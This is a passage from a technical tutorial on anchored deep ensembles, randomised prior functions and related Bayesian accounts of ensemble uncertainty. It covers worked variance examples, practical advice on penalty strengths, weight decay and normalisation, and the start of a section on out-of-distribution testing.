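The fourth row uses the exact formula, which gives an anchor variance of $1+1\times4\times1=5$. In the last row, each member adds its own independent noise of variance 1 to every target before training. The sum of the four noise terms, $e$, has variance 4, which is exactly what the ordinary anchored ensemble lacks.

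Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this repair, which combines noisy targets with a random anchor point, gives exact posterior samples when the model is linear and the prior and noise are normal. Both the noisy targets and the random anchor are necessary. Noisy targets with the ordinary regularised loss would give $\theta_1$ a variance of $4/25=0.16$, which is close to the posterior variance, but would give the free weight $\theta_2$ no variance.

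The relative error grows with the amount of data. With $N$ observations, the posterior variance is $1/(N+1)$ and the anchored variance is $1/(N+1)^2$. For the 100 training points in the previous section, these are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the anchored ensemble understates the variance about a hundredfold. The error matters less for a forecast of the next outcome, because the noise variance of 1 is much larger than either value. It matters more to someone who uses the variance between members alone, for instance to decide where to collect more data.

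Adding noise to the targets requires an estimate of the noise variance, and Gaussian noise can't be added to class labels in the same way. Researchers usually resample the training data instead. Pearce and colleagues note that the linear-regression method has had some success with neural networks, even though it does not reproduce the networks' true posterior.

### Too much correlation

With several weights, anchoring also distorts the correlations between them. If every weight has the same prior variance $v$, the anchored covariance is $\Sigma_\text{post}^2/v$. Squaring a covariance matrix keeps the directions of its long and short axes but increases the ratio of their lengths, which usually strengthens the correlations between weights.

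Pearce and colleagues give an example with three weights and a prior variance of 2. The posterior variances along the three axes are 1.11, 0.67 and 0.40, and anchoring reduces them to 0.62, 0.22 and 0.08. The correlation between the first two weights rises from 0.32 to 0.59.

They prove that anchoring overstates correlation for models with two weights, and say that numerical examples suggest the same for larger models. But anchoring can understate the correlation between some pairs of weights in larger models. For example, suppose three weights each have prior variance 2 and posterior variance 1, with posterior correlations of 0.5 between the first and second, $-0.5$ between the second and third, and 0.2 between the first and third. The formula gives a correlation of 0.12 between the first and third weights under anchoring. The prediction that anchoring understates variance is more reliable.

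### Where anchoring is exact

The error in the anchored ensemble's variance depends on how much the data have narrowed the prior. If the posterior variance in some direction is a fraction $s$ of the prior variance, the ensemble variance is a fraction $s^2$. For $\theta_1$, these fractions are 0.2 and 0.04. The two variances are equal only when the data carry no information about that direction ($s = 1$) or determine it exactly ($s = 0$).

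Free weights like $\theta_2$ have $s=1$, which is why the anchored ensemble matched the Bayesian answer for $\theta_2$ in the previous section. The match holds for any likelihood that is flat in that weight, even if it isn't normal.

The other exact case is a group of perfectly correlated weights. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example, and there are so many examples that the data fix $\theta_1+\theta_2$ at some value $c$. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the fit, so the data don't constrain $\theta_1-\theta_2$. An anchored member moves from its anchor point to the nearest pair of weights that add up to $c$, which leaves their difference unchanged. With prior variances of 1, the difference has variance 2 in the prior, in the posterior and across the members. The ensemble therefore gives the correct variance of 2 at the test input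 $(1,-1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are no longer equal.

Similar groups occur in ReLU networks when two hidden units switch on between the same pair of neighbouring training points. Pearce and colleagues constructed a network with two hidden units and training points at $-5$ and 5. Both units are off at 5, and at $-5$ they output 3 and 2.1, so the data determine only one combination of the two outgoing weights. The weights have variances of 0.169 and 0.338 under the posterior, and 0.166 and 0.338 in the anchored ensemble. The match is not quite exact because noise in the targets prevents the data from fully determining the combination.

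Free weights matter most for OOD detection because they can have a large effect on unfamiliar inputs and none on familiar ones. The four-observation model gives these variances for the prediction:

| Test input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Posterior variance | Anchored variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, like the training data | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| $(1,2)$, a new feature appears | 4.2 | 4.04 |
| $(10,0)$, a known feature is ten times larger | 20 | 4 |

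When an input has a new feature, the ensemble has almost all the variance it should. The input is even easier to separate from familiar ones than under the exact posterior, because the ensemble's variance on familiar inputs is too small. In the last row, the input is just as unfamiliar, but the prediction depends on a weight that the data have partly determined, so anchoring gives only a fifth of the correct variance. How well an anchored ensemble handles OOD inputs therefore depends on what makes them unusual.

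### From the algebra to real networks

The normal likelihood is exact for linear regression, and Pearce and colleagues showed in 2018 that it also holds for the final-layer weights of a network. The other weights affect the output nonlinearly, so they examined these by training small networks, freezing all the weights but one, and plotting the likelihood as that weight varied. They judged the plots close enough to normal for the analysis. The plots are weak evidence, since varying one weight at a time cannot show whether the likelihood has a curved shape when several weights change together.

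Classification can depart further from the assumption. In the two-point problem of the previous section, the likelihood keeps rising as $w$ grows, so there is no best-fitting weight for $\mu_\text{like}$ to represent. With a prior variance of 1, numerical integration gives a posterior variance of about 0.7, while anchored members have a variance of about 0.5. The posterior and the ensemble have nearly the same mean, about 0.7. In this small example, the ensemble still underestimates the posterior variance, as the theory predicts, even though the theory's assumption is clearly violated.

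Multiple minima are a more serious problem. The algebra describes a single peak of the posterior, but the members of a deep ensemble usually end at different peaks. Pearce and colleagues argue that many peaks differ only by symmetries such as swapped hidden units, so it does not matter which of these a member reaches. But Fort and colleagues found that separate training runs also reach different functions. The posterior weights each of these functions by its total probability, while the share of members that reach it depends on where they start and how the optimiser moves, and the anchored loss does not ensure that the two match.

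The claims for the method became more cautious between its two versions. The 2018 workshop paper says that anchoring performs Bayesian inference and that the ensemble converges to the corresponding Gaussian process as the networks grow in size and number. The 2020 paper calls the method approximately Bayesian and suggests that it did well on toy problems because wide networks have many free and strongly correlated weights.

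Pearce and colleagues also trained anchored ensembles on the Boston housing data, a standard regression data set of house prices, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensembles' predictions and those of the Gaussian process for ReLU networks. The divergence shrank as they widened the networks and as they added members, but a small divergence remained with 40 networks of 1,024 hidden units each. This would be expected if drawing anchors from the prior leaves some bias, although finite width and imperfect training could also contribute. The divergence alone does not show whether the ensemble's variance was too small.

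### Adding a random function instead

Osband and colleagues put the prior into the outputs rather than the weights. Their method, randomised prior functions, gives member $k$ a second network $p_k$ with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum

$$f_{\theta_k}(x)+p_k(x)$$

and training adjusts only $\theta_k$ so that the sum fits the member's own noisy copy of the data. Where there are data, the trainable network has to cancel $p_k$ and supply the right answer. Elsewhere the cancellation is usually imperfect, so some of the random function remains and the members disagree.

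Osband and colleagues developed the method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has never received a reward, all its training targets are zero, and ordinary networks may learn to predict zero everywhere, leaving no indication that an untried action could be worthwhile. Adding a random function to each member makes some members predict a reward in unvisited situations, which gives the program a reason to explore them.

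In a linear model with a squared penalty, the method is the same as anchoring. If a member's weights are $\theta=\tilde\theta+\delta$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the anchor point, then pulling $\theta$ towards $\tilde\theta$ means pulling $\delta$ towards zero, and the prediction is the fixed function $x^T\tilde\theta$ plus the trainable function $x^T\delta$. The two methods are not equivalent without the penalty, because the trainable part of $\theta_2$ would keep its random starting value. A starting variance of 0.25 would then make the total variance 1.25 instead of 1.

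In a deep network, anchoring and randomised prior functions differ because adding two lists of weights is not the same as adding two functions. Osband and colleagues report that randomised prior functions did significantly better than anchoring in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that a prior is easier to impose on a few outputs than on a huge number of weights, and that with a separate prior function, the starting weights do not also have to serve as the prior. The second advantage is smaller against the 2020 version of anchoring, which draws starting weights and anchor points separately. Their comparison was about exploration, so it does not show which method is better at recognising OOD images.

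The two methods also differ in the compute and memory they need. Randomised prior functions require running the extra network for every prediction, even after training. Anchoring needs memory for a second set of weights, but only during training.

### What an unmodified ensemble estimates

Most people train deep ensembles without anchors or added functions. One proposal for making these ensembles Bayesian is to stop training early, while the weights are still moving from their starting distribution towards the best fit. In the $\theta_1$ example, no stopping time gives both the correct mean and the correct variance. If members start with mean 0 and variance 1, their variance falls to the correct 0.2 when their mean has covered 55% of the distance to $S/4$, the average target, but the posterior mean is 80% of the way there.

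He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that an ensemble whose members train to convergence on squared error is not the posterior of any Gaussian process, even when the networks are infinitely wide and theory can describe them exactly. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, explain that this is because two different kernels are involved.

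The first, $\kappa$, is the covariance of the outputs of untrained networks with random weights. The second, $\Theta$, is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the prediction at another. With a single training point $x'$ and target $y$, an infinitely wide member that starts as the function $f_0$ ends at

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+r\,\bigl(y-f_0(x')\bigr),\qquad r=\frac{\Theta(x,x')}{\Theta(x',x')}$$

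Training corrects the starting function's error at $x'$ and carries a fraction $r$ of the correction over to $x$. The variance between members is therefore

$$\kappa(x,x)-2r\,\kappa(x,x')+r^2\kappa(x',x')$$

A Gaussian process posterior has the same form, but its $r$ comes from the prior kernel. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1 at each of the two inputs and 0.5 between them, while $\Theta$ is 2 at each and 0.6 between them. Then $r=0.3$ and the ensemble's variance is 0.79. The posterior variance is 0.75 if $\kappa$ is the prior kernel and 1.82 if $\Theta$ is.

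In this limit, the variance of an unmodified ensemble always lies between these two values. The first is a lower bound because the Gaussian process with kernel $\kappa$ uses the $r$ that minimizes the variance, and the second is an upper bound because $\Theta$ equals $\kappa$ plus a further covariance from the earlier layers.

He et al. add a fixed random function to each ensemble member, with covariance equal to the difference between $\Theta$ and the covariance of the ordinary starting functions. The new starting functions therefore have covariance $\Theta$, and the trained ensemble has the posterior variance for the prior $\Theta$. They prove that its predictions are more conservative than those of an ordinary ensemble in the infinite-width limit, and report that finite networks trained this way can also outperform ordinary ensembles in various OOD settings. The method resembles randomised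 prior functions, but the added function is more complicated to compute because it depends on the gradients of the member's own starting network.

The example also shows that the Bayesian answer depends on the prior. The exact posterior variance is 0.75 for a Bayesian neural network with independent normal priors on its weights, the kind of network that Pearce and colleagues use as the standard for anchoring. With the prior that He and colleagues use, the exact posterior variance for the same data is 1.82, more than twice as large.

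### Measuring novelty with one network

The infinite-width formula for the variance does not contain the training targets. In this limit, an unmodified ensemble's disagreement measures how novel an input is, because it depends on the architecture and on where the training inputs lie, but not on what the networks have learned to predict.

Zanger and colleagues relate ensemble variance to the error in random network distillation, a method that takes less compute and needs no ensemble. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed random network on the training inputs. A large copying error on a new input suggests that the input is unfamiliar. They prove that, for infinitely wide networks of the same design, half the expected squared error equals the ensemble variance. (One of their formulas omits the half, but their later theorem includes it.) They also show that changing the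 network being copied can produce errors with the same spread as the posterior for the prior $\Theta$.

The result also covers small ensembles. If the copying network has $K$ outputs, half its average squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ ensemble members. The standard deviation of this variance estimate is 71% of the true variance for an ensemble of five and 47% for an ensemble of ten. Even an ensemble of perfect posterior samples would therefore give a noisy variance estimate at any single input.

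Zanger and colleagues checked the equivalence with two-layer networks, ten training points and 512 networks or outputs. The discrepancy fell sharply as the networks became wider. They call the relationship at finite width, where networks learn features from their targets, a critical open question. Real image classifiers learn such features, so their disagreement may depend on the labels in ways this theory does not cover.

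### A frequentist account

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain unmodified ensembles without starting from a prior. In frequentist statistics, uncertainty is how much an estimate would change if one repeated the whole procedure with new data. For a neural network, this also means new starting weights and a new order of examples. Jain and Bates approximate new data with the bootstrap, giving every training example a random weight and retraining. They split the resulting mutual information into a part due to the change of data and a part due to the randomness of training.

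They applied this to four classification tasks. For three of them, they trained an ensemble of ten models on each of ten reweighted data sets. For ImageNet, the fourth, they used ensembles of four models and four reweighted data sets. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across test examples.

| Data set | Data part, relative to training part | Ordinary ensemble, relative to training part |
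|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| AG News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Training randomness made up the larger part of the total on every task, and an ordinary ensemble recovered most of it. The two also ranked the test examples similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Sluijterman and colleagues are right that members sharing one data set cannot reflect variation in the data, but that variation contributed less than training randomness here.

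Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as data accumulate. They conclude that deep ensembles work because the ensembles capture the larger part of this asymptotically correct estimate.

The experiments are more convincing than this last step, because the theorem assumes that the model is correct and that the data identify a single best set of weights. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. If training found that single best set, the starting weights would make no difference and the training part would be zero. The theorem therefore supports the part that ordinary ensembles leave out. In the linear model, this is the uncertainty about $\theta_1$, while the starting weights account for all the spread in $\theta_2$. The measurements show that the starting weights contribute more to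 the spread in real networks than the theorem allows.

### Whether a posterior is the right standard

One could argue that ensembles should not be judged by whether they are Bayesian. Flagging unfamiliar inputs requires giving them higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones, but the variances need not equal those of a posterior. A posterior is also only as good as its prior, and priors on network weights rarely express anyone's considered beliefs. Training randomness seems useful in practice, yet Jain and Bates point out that standard Bayesian formulations cannot account for it. Osband and colleagues want some source of disagreement that does not come from the data, but call themselves "ambivalent" about whether it is philosophically Bayesian.

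Early experiments with anchoring give this view some support. When Pearce and colleagues used ensembles to control a simulated trolley with a pole balanced on it, anchoring did no better than an ordinary ensemble. They suggested that its protection against overfitting may not help in a task without noise. In a later version with added noise, they found that anchored ensembles performed best.

The usual reply, given by Osband and colleagues, is the classical result from decision theory that only Bayesian decision rules are admissible. Roughly, this means that some Bayesian rule can improve on any rule that is not Bayesian. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the result guarantees a better rule for some prior but doesn't guarantee that approximating the posterior for a convenient prior will help.

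A more practical reply is that the training data cannot show how much members should disagree where there are no data. A posterior at least derives that amount from a stated assumption. Without the posterior variance of 0.2 for comparison, we could not tell that the anchored 0.04 was too small, or that noisy targets would correct it. The posterior is therefore a useful standard for finding such errors, even when its prior is debatable. It cannot replace a test on real OOD inputs, because an ensemble could exactly match the posterior for a poor prior and still make confident errors.

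## Setting up and training an anchored ensemble

An anchored ensemble needs little code beyond an ordinary training loop, but someone has to choose the numbers in its penalty. A bad choice rarely makes training fail outright. More often the members fit the data well and the ensemble reports the wrong uncertainty, so each step needs its own check. The procedure of Pearce and colleagues runs as follows:

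1. For regression, estimate the noise variance of the targets, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$.
2. Choose a prior variance for the weights of each layer.
3. Compute the penalty strengths $\gamma_i$, which make up $\Gamma$.
4. Draw an anchor point from the prior for each member, and store it.
5. Give each member its starting weights.
6. Train each member on the anchored loss.
7. Combine the members' predictions.

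### Noise and prior variances

A network's own errors are a poor estimate of the noise. They are too small on training data, because the network has partly fitted the noise, and too large on held-out data, because they include the network's mistakes. Pearce and colleagues instead tuned the noise variance and the prior variances on the Gaussian process that corresponds to the network. They held out 20% of the data, tried a grid of values, and looked for a high marginal likelihood (the probability of the training data, averaged over the prior) and a low NLL on the held-out part. For larger data sets they cut the training part to 2,000 points, because exact inference became too slow. They then used the chosen values for the networks, and only the learning rate, batch size and length of training needed separate tuning.

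If the noise estimate is too high, the penalty is too strong and members miss patterns that an ordinary network would learn. If it is too low, members fit the noise, and too many held-out outcomes fall outside the predicted intervals. The estimate is easy to get wrong when rescaling the targets, because multiplying them by 10 multiplies the noise variance by 100.

For networks with one hidden layer, Pearce and colleagues chose only one number to set the prior, the variance of the first-layer biases (the constants added to each hidden unit's input). They divided it by the number of inputs to get the variance of the first-layer weights, and gave the final-layer weights a variance of $1/H$, where $H$ is the number of hidden units. For the Boston housing data, which has 13 inputs, the first-layer biases had a variance of 10 and the first-layer weights a variance of 0.77.

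The $1/H$ rule stops the output from growing with the width of the network. For a ReLU network with one input $x$ and one hidden layer, the prior variance of the output, ignoring any final bias, is

$$H\,\sigma_{W_2}^2\cdot\frac{\sigma_{W_1}^2x^2+\sigma_{b_1}^2}{2}$$

where $\sigma_{W_1}^2$, $\sigma_{b_1}^2$ and $\sigma_{W_2}^2$ are the prior variances of the first-layer weights, first-layer biases and final-layer weights. With 1,000 hidden units, both first-layer variances at 10 and the final-layer variance at $1/1000$, the output at $x=0$ has a standard deviation of 2.2. If the final-layer weights also had variance 10, it would be 224, which is absurd for targets between $-1$ and 1.

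Each anchor point is a draw from the prior, so the anchor points can be used to check these choices quickly. Loading them into untrained networks and plotting the outputs shows which functions are plausible under the prior. It is a warning sign if a classifier's untrained networks are already almost certain about every input.

Held-out data from the training distribution can't determine the right prior variance for a weight that inputs from that distribution don't constrain. Using one variance per layer assumes that the value that suits the weights the data do constrain also suits the rest. For image data, this means assuming that ink in a corner that is blank in every training image could matter about as much as ink in the middle.

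### Computing the penalty

The earlier toy regression problem had 20 training points, an assumed noise variance of 0.08 and a first-layer prior variance of 10. With 1,000 hidden units, the $1/H$ rule gives the final layer a prior variance of 0.001. The two layers then need very different penalties:

| | First-layer weight | Final-layer weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | 10 | 0.001 |
| Penalty strength $\gamma$ | 0.008 | 80 |
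| Coefficient in the loss, $\gamma/N$ | 0.0004 | 4 |
| Penalty for moving one prior standard deviation from the anchor | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The last row explains the difference. The penalty measures distance in prior standard deviations, and one standard deviation is 3.2 for a first-layer weight but only 0.03 for a final-layer weight. A single penalty strength for all layers would be wrong by a factor of up to 10,000. A strength of 0.008 would leave the final layer almost free to overfit, while 80 would hold the first layer so close to its random anchor that the hidden units could hardly adapt to the data.

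Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, used one prior variance for every weight. This is consistent as long as the anchor points come from the same distribution, but it gives a different prior over functions, whose spread depends on the network's width. Ghorbanian and colleagues warn that a shared variance therefore needs careful tuning.

Pearce and colleagues used weight variances of 7.5, 0.02 and 0.2 in the successive layers of a toy classifier trained on 30 points. With $\gamma=1/(2\sigma_\text{prior}^2)$, the coefficients in the loss are about 0.002, 0.83 and 0.083, so the middle layer has the strongest penalty.

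### Why the penalty uses the size of the whole dataset

The prior enters the posterior once, however many examples there are. Dividing the whole expression by $N$ turns the sum of the examples' errors into a mean and gives the penalty a factor of $1/N$. The mean error over a batch estimates the mean over all $N$ examples, so the penalty keeps its factor of $1/N$ whatever the batch size.

Dividing by the batch size instead is an easy mistake, because the code computes the loss from one batch at a time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Pearce and colleagues, with 40,000 training images and batches of 300, this mistake would make the penalty 133 times too strong. In the linear model with 100 training points, a batch size of 10 would pull $\theta_1$ 9% of the way from its least-squares value to its anchor, instead of 1%. A sign of the mistake is that the fit gets noticeably worse as batches get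 smaller. Code that sums the errors over a batch of size $B$, instead of averaging them, needs a factor of $B/N$ on the penalty.

### Anchor points and starting weights

Each member needs its own random seed. Members that share a seed for everything are identical, which shows up immediately as zero variance between them. Each member's anchor point must also stay fixed. If a program redraws it when resuming an interrupted run, the penalty jumps and the member starts moving towards the new anchor point. Storage is rarely a problem. The CIFAR-10 network had 8.7 million weights, so each anchor point takes about 35 megabytes and can be deleted after training.

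Starting each member at its anchor point, as in the 2018 version, is convenient and gives every free weight its correct value before training begins. In the linear model, $\theta_2$ contributes the correct variance of 4 from the first step. But the same distribution then has to serve as both the prior and a stable starting point, and a variance of 10 may suit a prior better than a starting point.

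Pearce and colleagues say that their experiments benefited from starting the weights separately from the anchors, as in the 2020 version, and Lorsung did the same. Training must then continue after the network has fit the data, because free weights approach their anchors slowly. To check whether training has lasted long enough, one can track each layer's average squared distance from the anchor, divided by the prior variance. This figure begins near 1 when the starting weights are small. If it is still falling when training stops, some free weights have not reached their anchors.

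Validation loss cannot replace this check, because it can level off while $\theta_2$ is still far from its anchor.

### Early stopping as a substitute

Duvenaud and colleagues proposed in 2016 that stopping training early could make an ordinary ensemble approximately Bayesian. Free weights keep their starting spread, which is correct if the starting distribution is the intended prior. The method doesn't need $\Gamma$ or stored anchors.

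The weakness of early stopping is that one stopping time has to suit every weight. Gradient descent moves weights faster the more strongly they affect the loss, but this order need not match how much the data should narrow each weight's prior. Even for the single weight $\theta_1$, no stopping time gave both the right mean and the right variance.

Pearce and colleagues found that carefully tuning when to stop training improved the unconstrained ensemble somewhat on their simulated pole-balancing task with added noise, but the anchored ensemble still did better. The test measured how well the ensembles controlled the pole, averaged over five runs, so it is only indirect evidence about their uncertainty on OOD inputs.

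### Combining the predictions

Pearce and colleagues combine the members' predictions as in any deep ensemble, computing the variance across members with a divisor of $M-1$ and adding the single noise variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ estimated at the start. A forecast of a new outcome needs this total variance, because leaving out the noise makes the forecast overconfident. The noise term makes no difference when flagging unfamiliar inputs, because adding the same constant to every score does not change how the inputs rank.

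### How many members

Pearce and colleagues used five to ten networks for tasks with one to ten outputs. Describing a posterior over millions of weights would take far more networks, but they needed only the distribution of the prediction, which has few dimensions regardless of the number of inputs.

If the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the relative error of the variance estimate is about $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. This formula gives the earlier figures of 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Reducing the error to 20% takes 51 members, and reducing it to 10% takes 201.

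The effect of ensemble size depends on how much the true variance differs between OOD and familiar inputs. Suppose the variance estimates for different inputs are independent. If the true variance is 100 times larger on OOD inputs, five members give an AUROC above 0.999. If it is only twice as large, five members give 0.74 and eleven give 0.86. Knowing the true variances exactly would give 1 in both cases, so a low AUROC from a small ensemble may be due to its size as well as its loss function.

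In the regression results of Pearce and colleagues, extra members helped most on two data sets with estimated noise close to zero. Going from five to ten networks reduced the NLL from 0.96 to 0.52 on one about the energy use of buildings and from 0.37 to 0.18 on one about yachts. The reduction was at most 0.12 on the other eight data sets. With so little noise, almost all the forecast variance came from the disagreement between members. If that variance comes out too small by chance, the NLL can rise sharply, because it divides the squared error by the variance. Under the normal assumption, the average of one over the estimated variance is infinite with three members, twice its correct value with five, and 1.29 times its correct value with ten.

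### Normalisation layers

The prior becomes harder to interpret in networks with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, subtracts from each unit's input its average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling all the weights that feed the unit doubles the input, its average and its standard deviation, so the result stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the weight vector.

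The prior variance of those weights then drops out. Let $v$ be their prior variance, and write the anchor as $\sqrt{v}\,z$, where each entry of $z$ is a standard normal draw. Since the length of the weight vector has no effect on the predictions, the optimiser can set it to whatever makes the penalty smallest. For a direction $u$ (a vector of length 1) with $u\cdot z$ positive, the smallest penalty in regression is

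$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{N}\left(\lVert z\rVert^2-(u\cdot z)^2\right)$$

This does not contain the prior variance $v$, so changing $v$ from 0.1 to 10 changes the course of training but not which function minimises the loss. The anchor still pulls the weights towards its own direction, so it can still make members differ. But the size of the outputs now depends on the final layer and on the normalisation layers' scale and shift parameters, which need priors too.

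The penalty in the regularised loss favours no direction for the weight vector. It only shortens the vector, so each gradient step turns it further. This makes the penalty act more like a higher learning rate than like a prior.

Batch normalisation causes a second problem because, during training, it makes the prediction for one example depend on the others in its batch, while the MAP derivation assumes that the loss is a sum over separate examples. Layer normalisation avoids this by rescaling within a single example, but it fixes the size of the signal it passes on. Placed just before the final layer, it bounds the output, so in regression the members' predictions can no longer diverge in proportion to distance from the training data. Pearce and colleagues list no normalisation layers for their CIFAR-10 network, so their results do not cover either case.

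### Optimisers with separate weight decay

AdamW and similar optimisers apply weight decay as a separate step, shrinking every weight slightly towards zero after each gradient update. For an anchored ensemble, weight decay should be set to zero in any optimiser, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their anchors.

Weight decay can undo most of the effect of anchoring. Under ordinary gradient descent with 100 training points and $\gamma=1$, the anchored loss pulls $\theta_2$ towards its anchor with strength 0.02 per unit of distance. A weight decay of 0.01 pulls it towards zero with half that strength, so $\theta_2$ settles two thirds of the way from zero to its anchor and contributes a variance of 1.78 instead of 4. With 10,000 training points, the anchor's pull is 100 times weaker, so $\theta_2$ gets only 2% of the way and the anchored ensemble behaves like a regularised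 one.

Changing the separate step to shrink weights towards the anchor is equivalent to using the anchored loss in ordinary gradient descent, but not in Adam. Adam rescales the gradients of the loss but not the separate step, so the balance between data and anchor depends on the size of the gradients instead of on $\gamma$. Keeping the penalty inside the loss avoids this problem because the whole gradient is zero at a minimum, and rescaling it has no effect there. Noise from small batches makes this balance slightly inexact.

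### Tuning for the ensemble instead of one network

The best penalty for a single network may not be the best for an ensemble, because averaging cancels some of the members' errors. Most people still tune the penalty on one network and use that value for every member. For squared error, the ensemble's error equals the members' average error minus the variance of their predictions. If three members predict 2, 3 and 4 and the truth is 3.5, their average squared error is 0.917, the variance is 0.667 and the ensemble's squared error is 0.25. A weaker penalty that makes each member slightly worse can therefore improve the ensemble if it increases the variance by more than it increases the average error.

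*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) measures how much this matters for ordinary weight decay. The paper reports a grid search over weight decay values on four classification tasks, with every value scored on a validation set that no member had trained on. One strategy picked the value that gave the individual networks the lowest average NLL, and the other picked the value that gave the ensemble the lowest NLL. The table gives the test results of the full ensembles. In each pair, the first result uses the value tuned on single networks. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

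| Task | Members | Weight decay | Error (%) | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 0.00075 / 0.00056 | 4.09 / 4.12 | 0.129 / 0.127 | 0.009 / 0.006 |
| NCI1 graphs | 4 | 0.0032 / 0.0027 | 19.22 / 18.47 | 0.443 / 0.435 | 0.034 / 0.034 |
| Covertype tabular data | 8 | 0.000056 / 0.000018 | 3.31 / 3.16 | 0.084 / 0.083 | 0.001 / 0.004 |
| AG News articles | 8 | 0.000056 / 0.000056 | 7.55 / 7.55 | 0.232 / 0.232 | 0.020 / 0.020 |

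Tuning weight decay on the whole ensemble instead of a single network gave a weaker value on three tasks and the same value on the fourth. The gains were small, and calibration got worse on Covertype. Since tuning on the ensemble means training all its networks for every value tried, tuning on a single network is a reasonable way to save compute.

The case for evaluating the ensemble as a whole is stronger for early stopping, where doing so adds almost no overhead if the members train in parallel. In a separate experiment without weight decay, Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each network when its own validation NLL had not improved for ten epochs with stopping all of them when the ensemble's had not. Stopping them together consistently gave lower error and NLL. It also let the members train for longer, which generally made their individual NLLs worse. Results were worst when each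 member had a separate validation set, because no data then remained to evaluate the ensemble.

These experiments used weight decay towards zero, and the results may not carry over to anchoring. Raising the prior variance of an anchored ensemble weakens the penalty and moves the anchor points further apart, and both changes affect diversity. The scores also came from in-distribution test data, so they don't measure the effect of weights that the training data leave unconstrained.

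### Choosing a prior over functions

People rarely have beliefs about individual weights, but they may know how quickly the output should vary with the input. A prior on the weights can get this rate of variation wrong even when the prior's overall scale looks sensible. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a synthetic regression problem whose training points lay in separate clusters. The paper compares an ordinary ensemble of ten networks with two versions of randomised prior functions, in which each member includes a fixed random function. Both the ordinary ensemble and the version that used random ReLU networks as the fixed functions were confident in the gaps between clusters.

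The random ReLU networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data. A straight line has only two degrees of freedom, so two clusters determine it and leave no uncertainty in the gap. This is a property of the prior, so an ensemble that matched the posterior perfectly would have the same fault. It need not affect every ReLU prior. The function bends at the inputs where hidden units switch on, and the biases control where those bends are. Without biases, a ReLU network is exactly straight along any line outwards from the origin. Pearce and colleagues gave the first-layer biases a variance of at least 10 in their toy regressions with ReLU units, and their anchored ensembles closely followed the Gaussian process between the data points.

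Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the ReLU networks with sums of cosine waves of random frequency. For each member they used

$$g(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and random shifts $b_i$. With normally distributed frequencies of standard deviation $1/\ell$, this approximates a Gaussian process with kernel $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$. The lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs become nearly unrelated. On the same problem, the new ensemble's uncertainty grew with distance from the data, including inside the gaps.

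The lengthscale directly controls the uncertainty in a gap between observations. With noiseless observations at $-1$ and 1, the exact posterior variance at 0 is 0.96 for $\ell=0.5$, 0.35 for $\ell=1$ and 0.03 for $\ell=2$, compared with a prior variance of 1. But the kernel assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs. Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend it only where distance is a meaningful measure of similarity, which is doubtful for the raw pixels of photographs.

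To use such a prior with anchoring, one has to translate it into weights, so Ghorbanian and colleagues trained networks to fit curves from the prior and used the trained weights as anchor points. They started all these networks from slightly altered copies of the same weights, because otherwise differences between the trained networks would partly reflect their starting weights instead of the curves they fitted.

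One study fitted 100 networks, each with 7,801 weights, to curves from each of several priors. The average variance of the trained weights rose from 0.0018 for slowly varying curves to 0.067 for rapidly varying ones. For the rapidly varying curves, the variance was 0.132 in the final layer and 0.0097 in the first, so a single shared variance would not have fitted either layer.

Correlations between weights mattered in addition to the separate variances for each layer. When Ghorbanian and colleagues drew new weights independently with the right mean and variance for each layer, the resulting functions followed the average trend but missed how the uncertainty varied across the input range. Including the correlations approximately recovered this pattern. In the trained ensembles, ignoring the correlations gave a poorer fit when the prior was restrictive and too little uncertainty when it was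 flexible.

Their penalty therefore replaces the diagonal $\Gamma$ with the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix. An estimate from 100 networks can cover at most 99 independent directions in the space of 7,801 weights. The penalty has no effect in the remaining directions, so any spread there depends on the initialization and the course of training.

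## Testing confidence on out-of-distribution inputs

A held-out test set from the training distribution can measure how well an ensemble predicts, but it cannot reliably distinguish the effects of the three losses, because free weights such as $\theta_2$ affect predictions only on unfamiliar inputs. Lower confidence on those inputs is an improvement only if the ensemble stays confident where confidence is warranted.

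### Choosing the test inputs

Researchers use four main kinds of unfamiliar input:

- Held-out classes. The network trains on some classes of a data set and meets the others only in the test. All the images come from the same source, so differences in style or resolution can't give the new classes away.
- Other data sets, such as letters for a network trained on digits. These are easy to obtain, but a good result may reflect differences in background or image quality instead of content.
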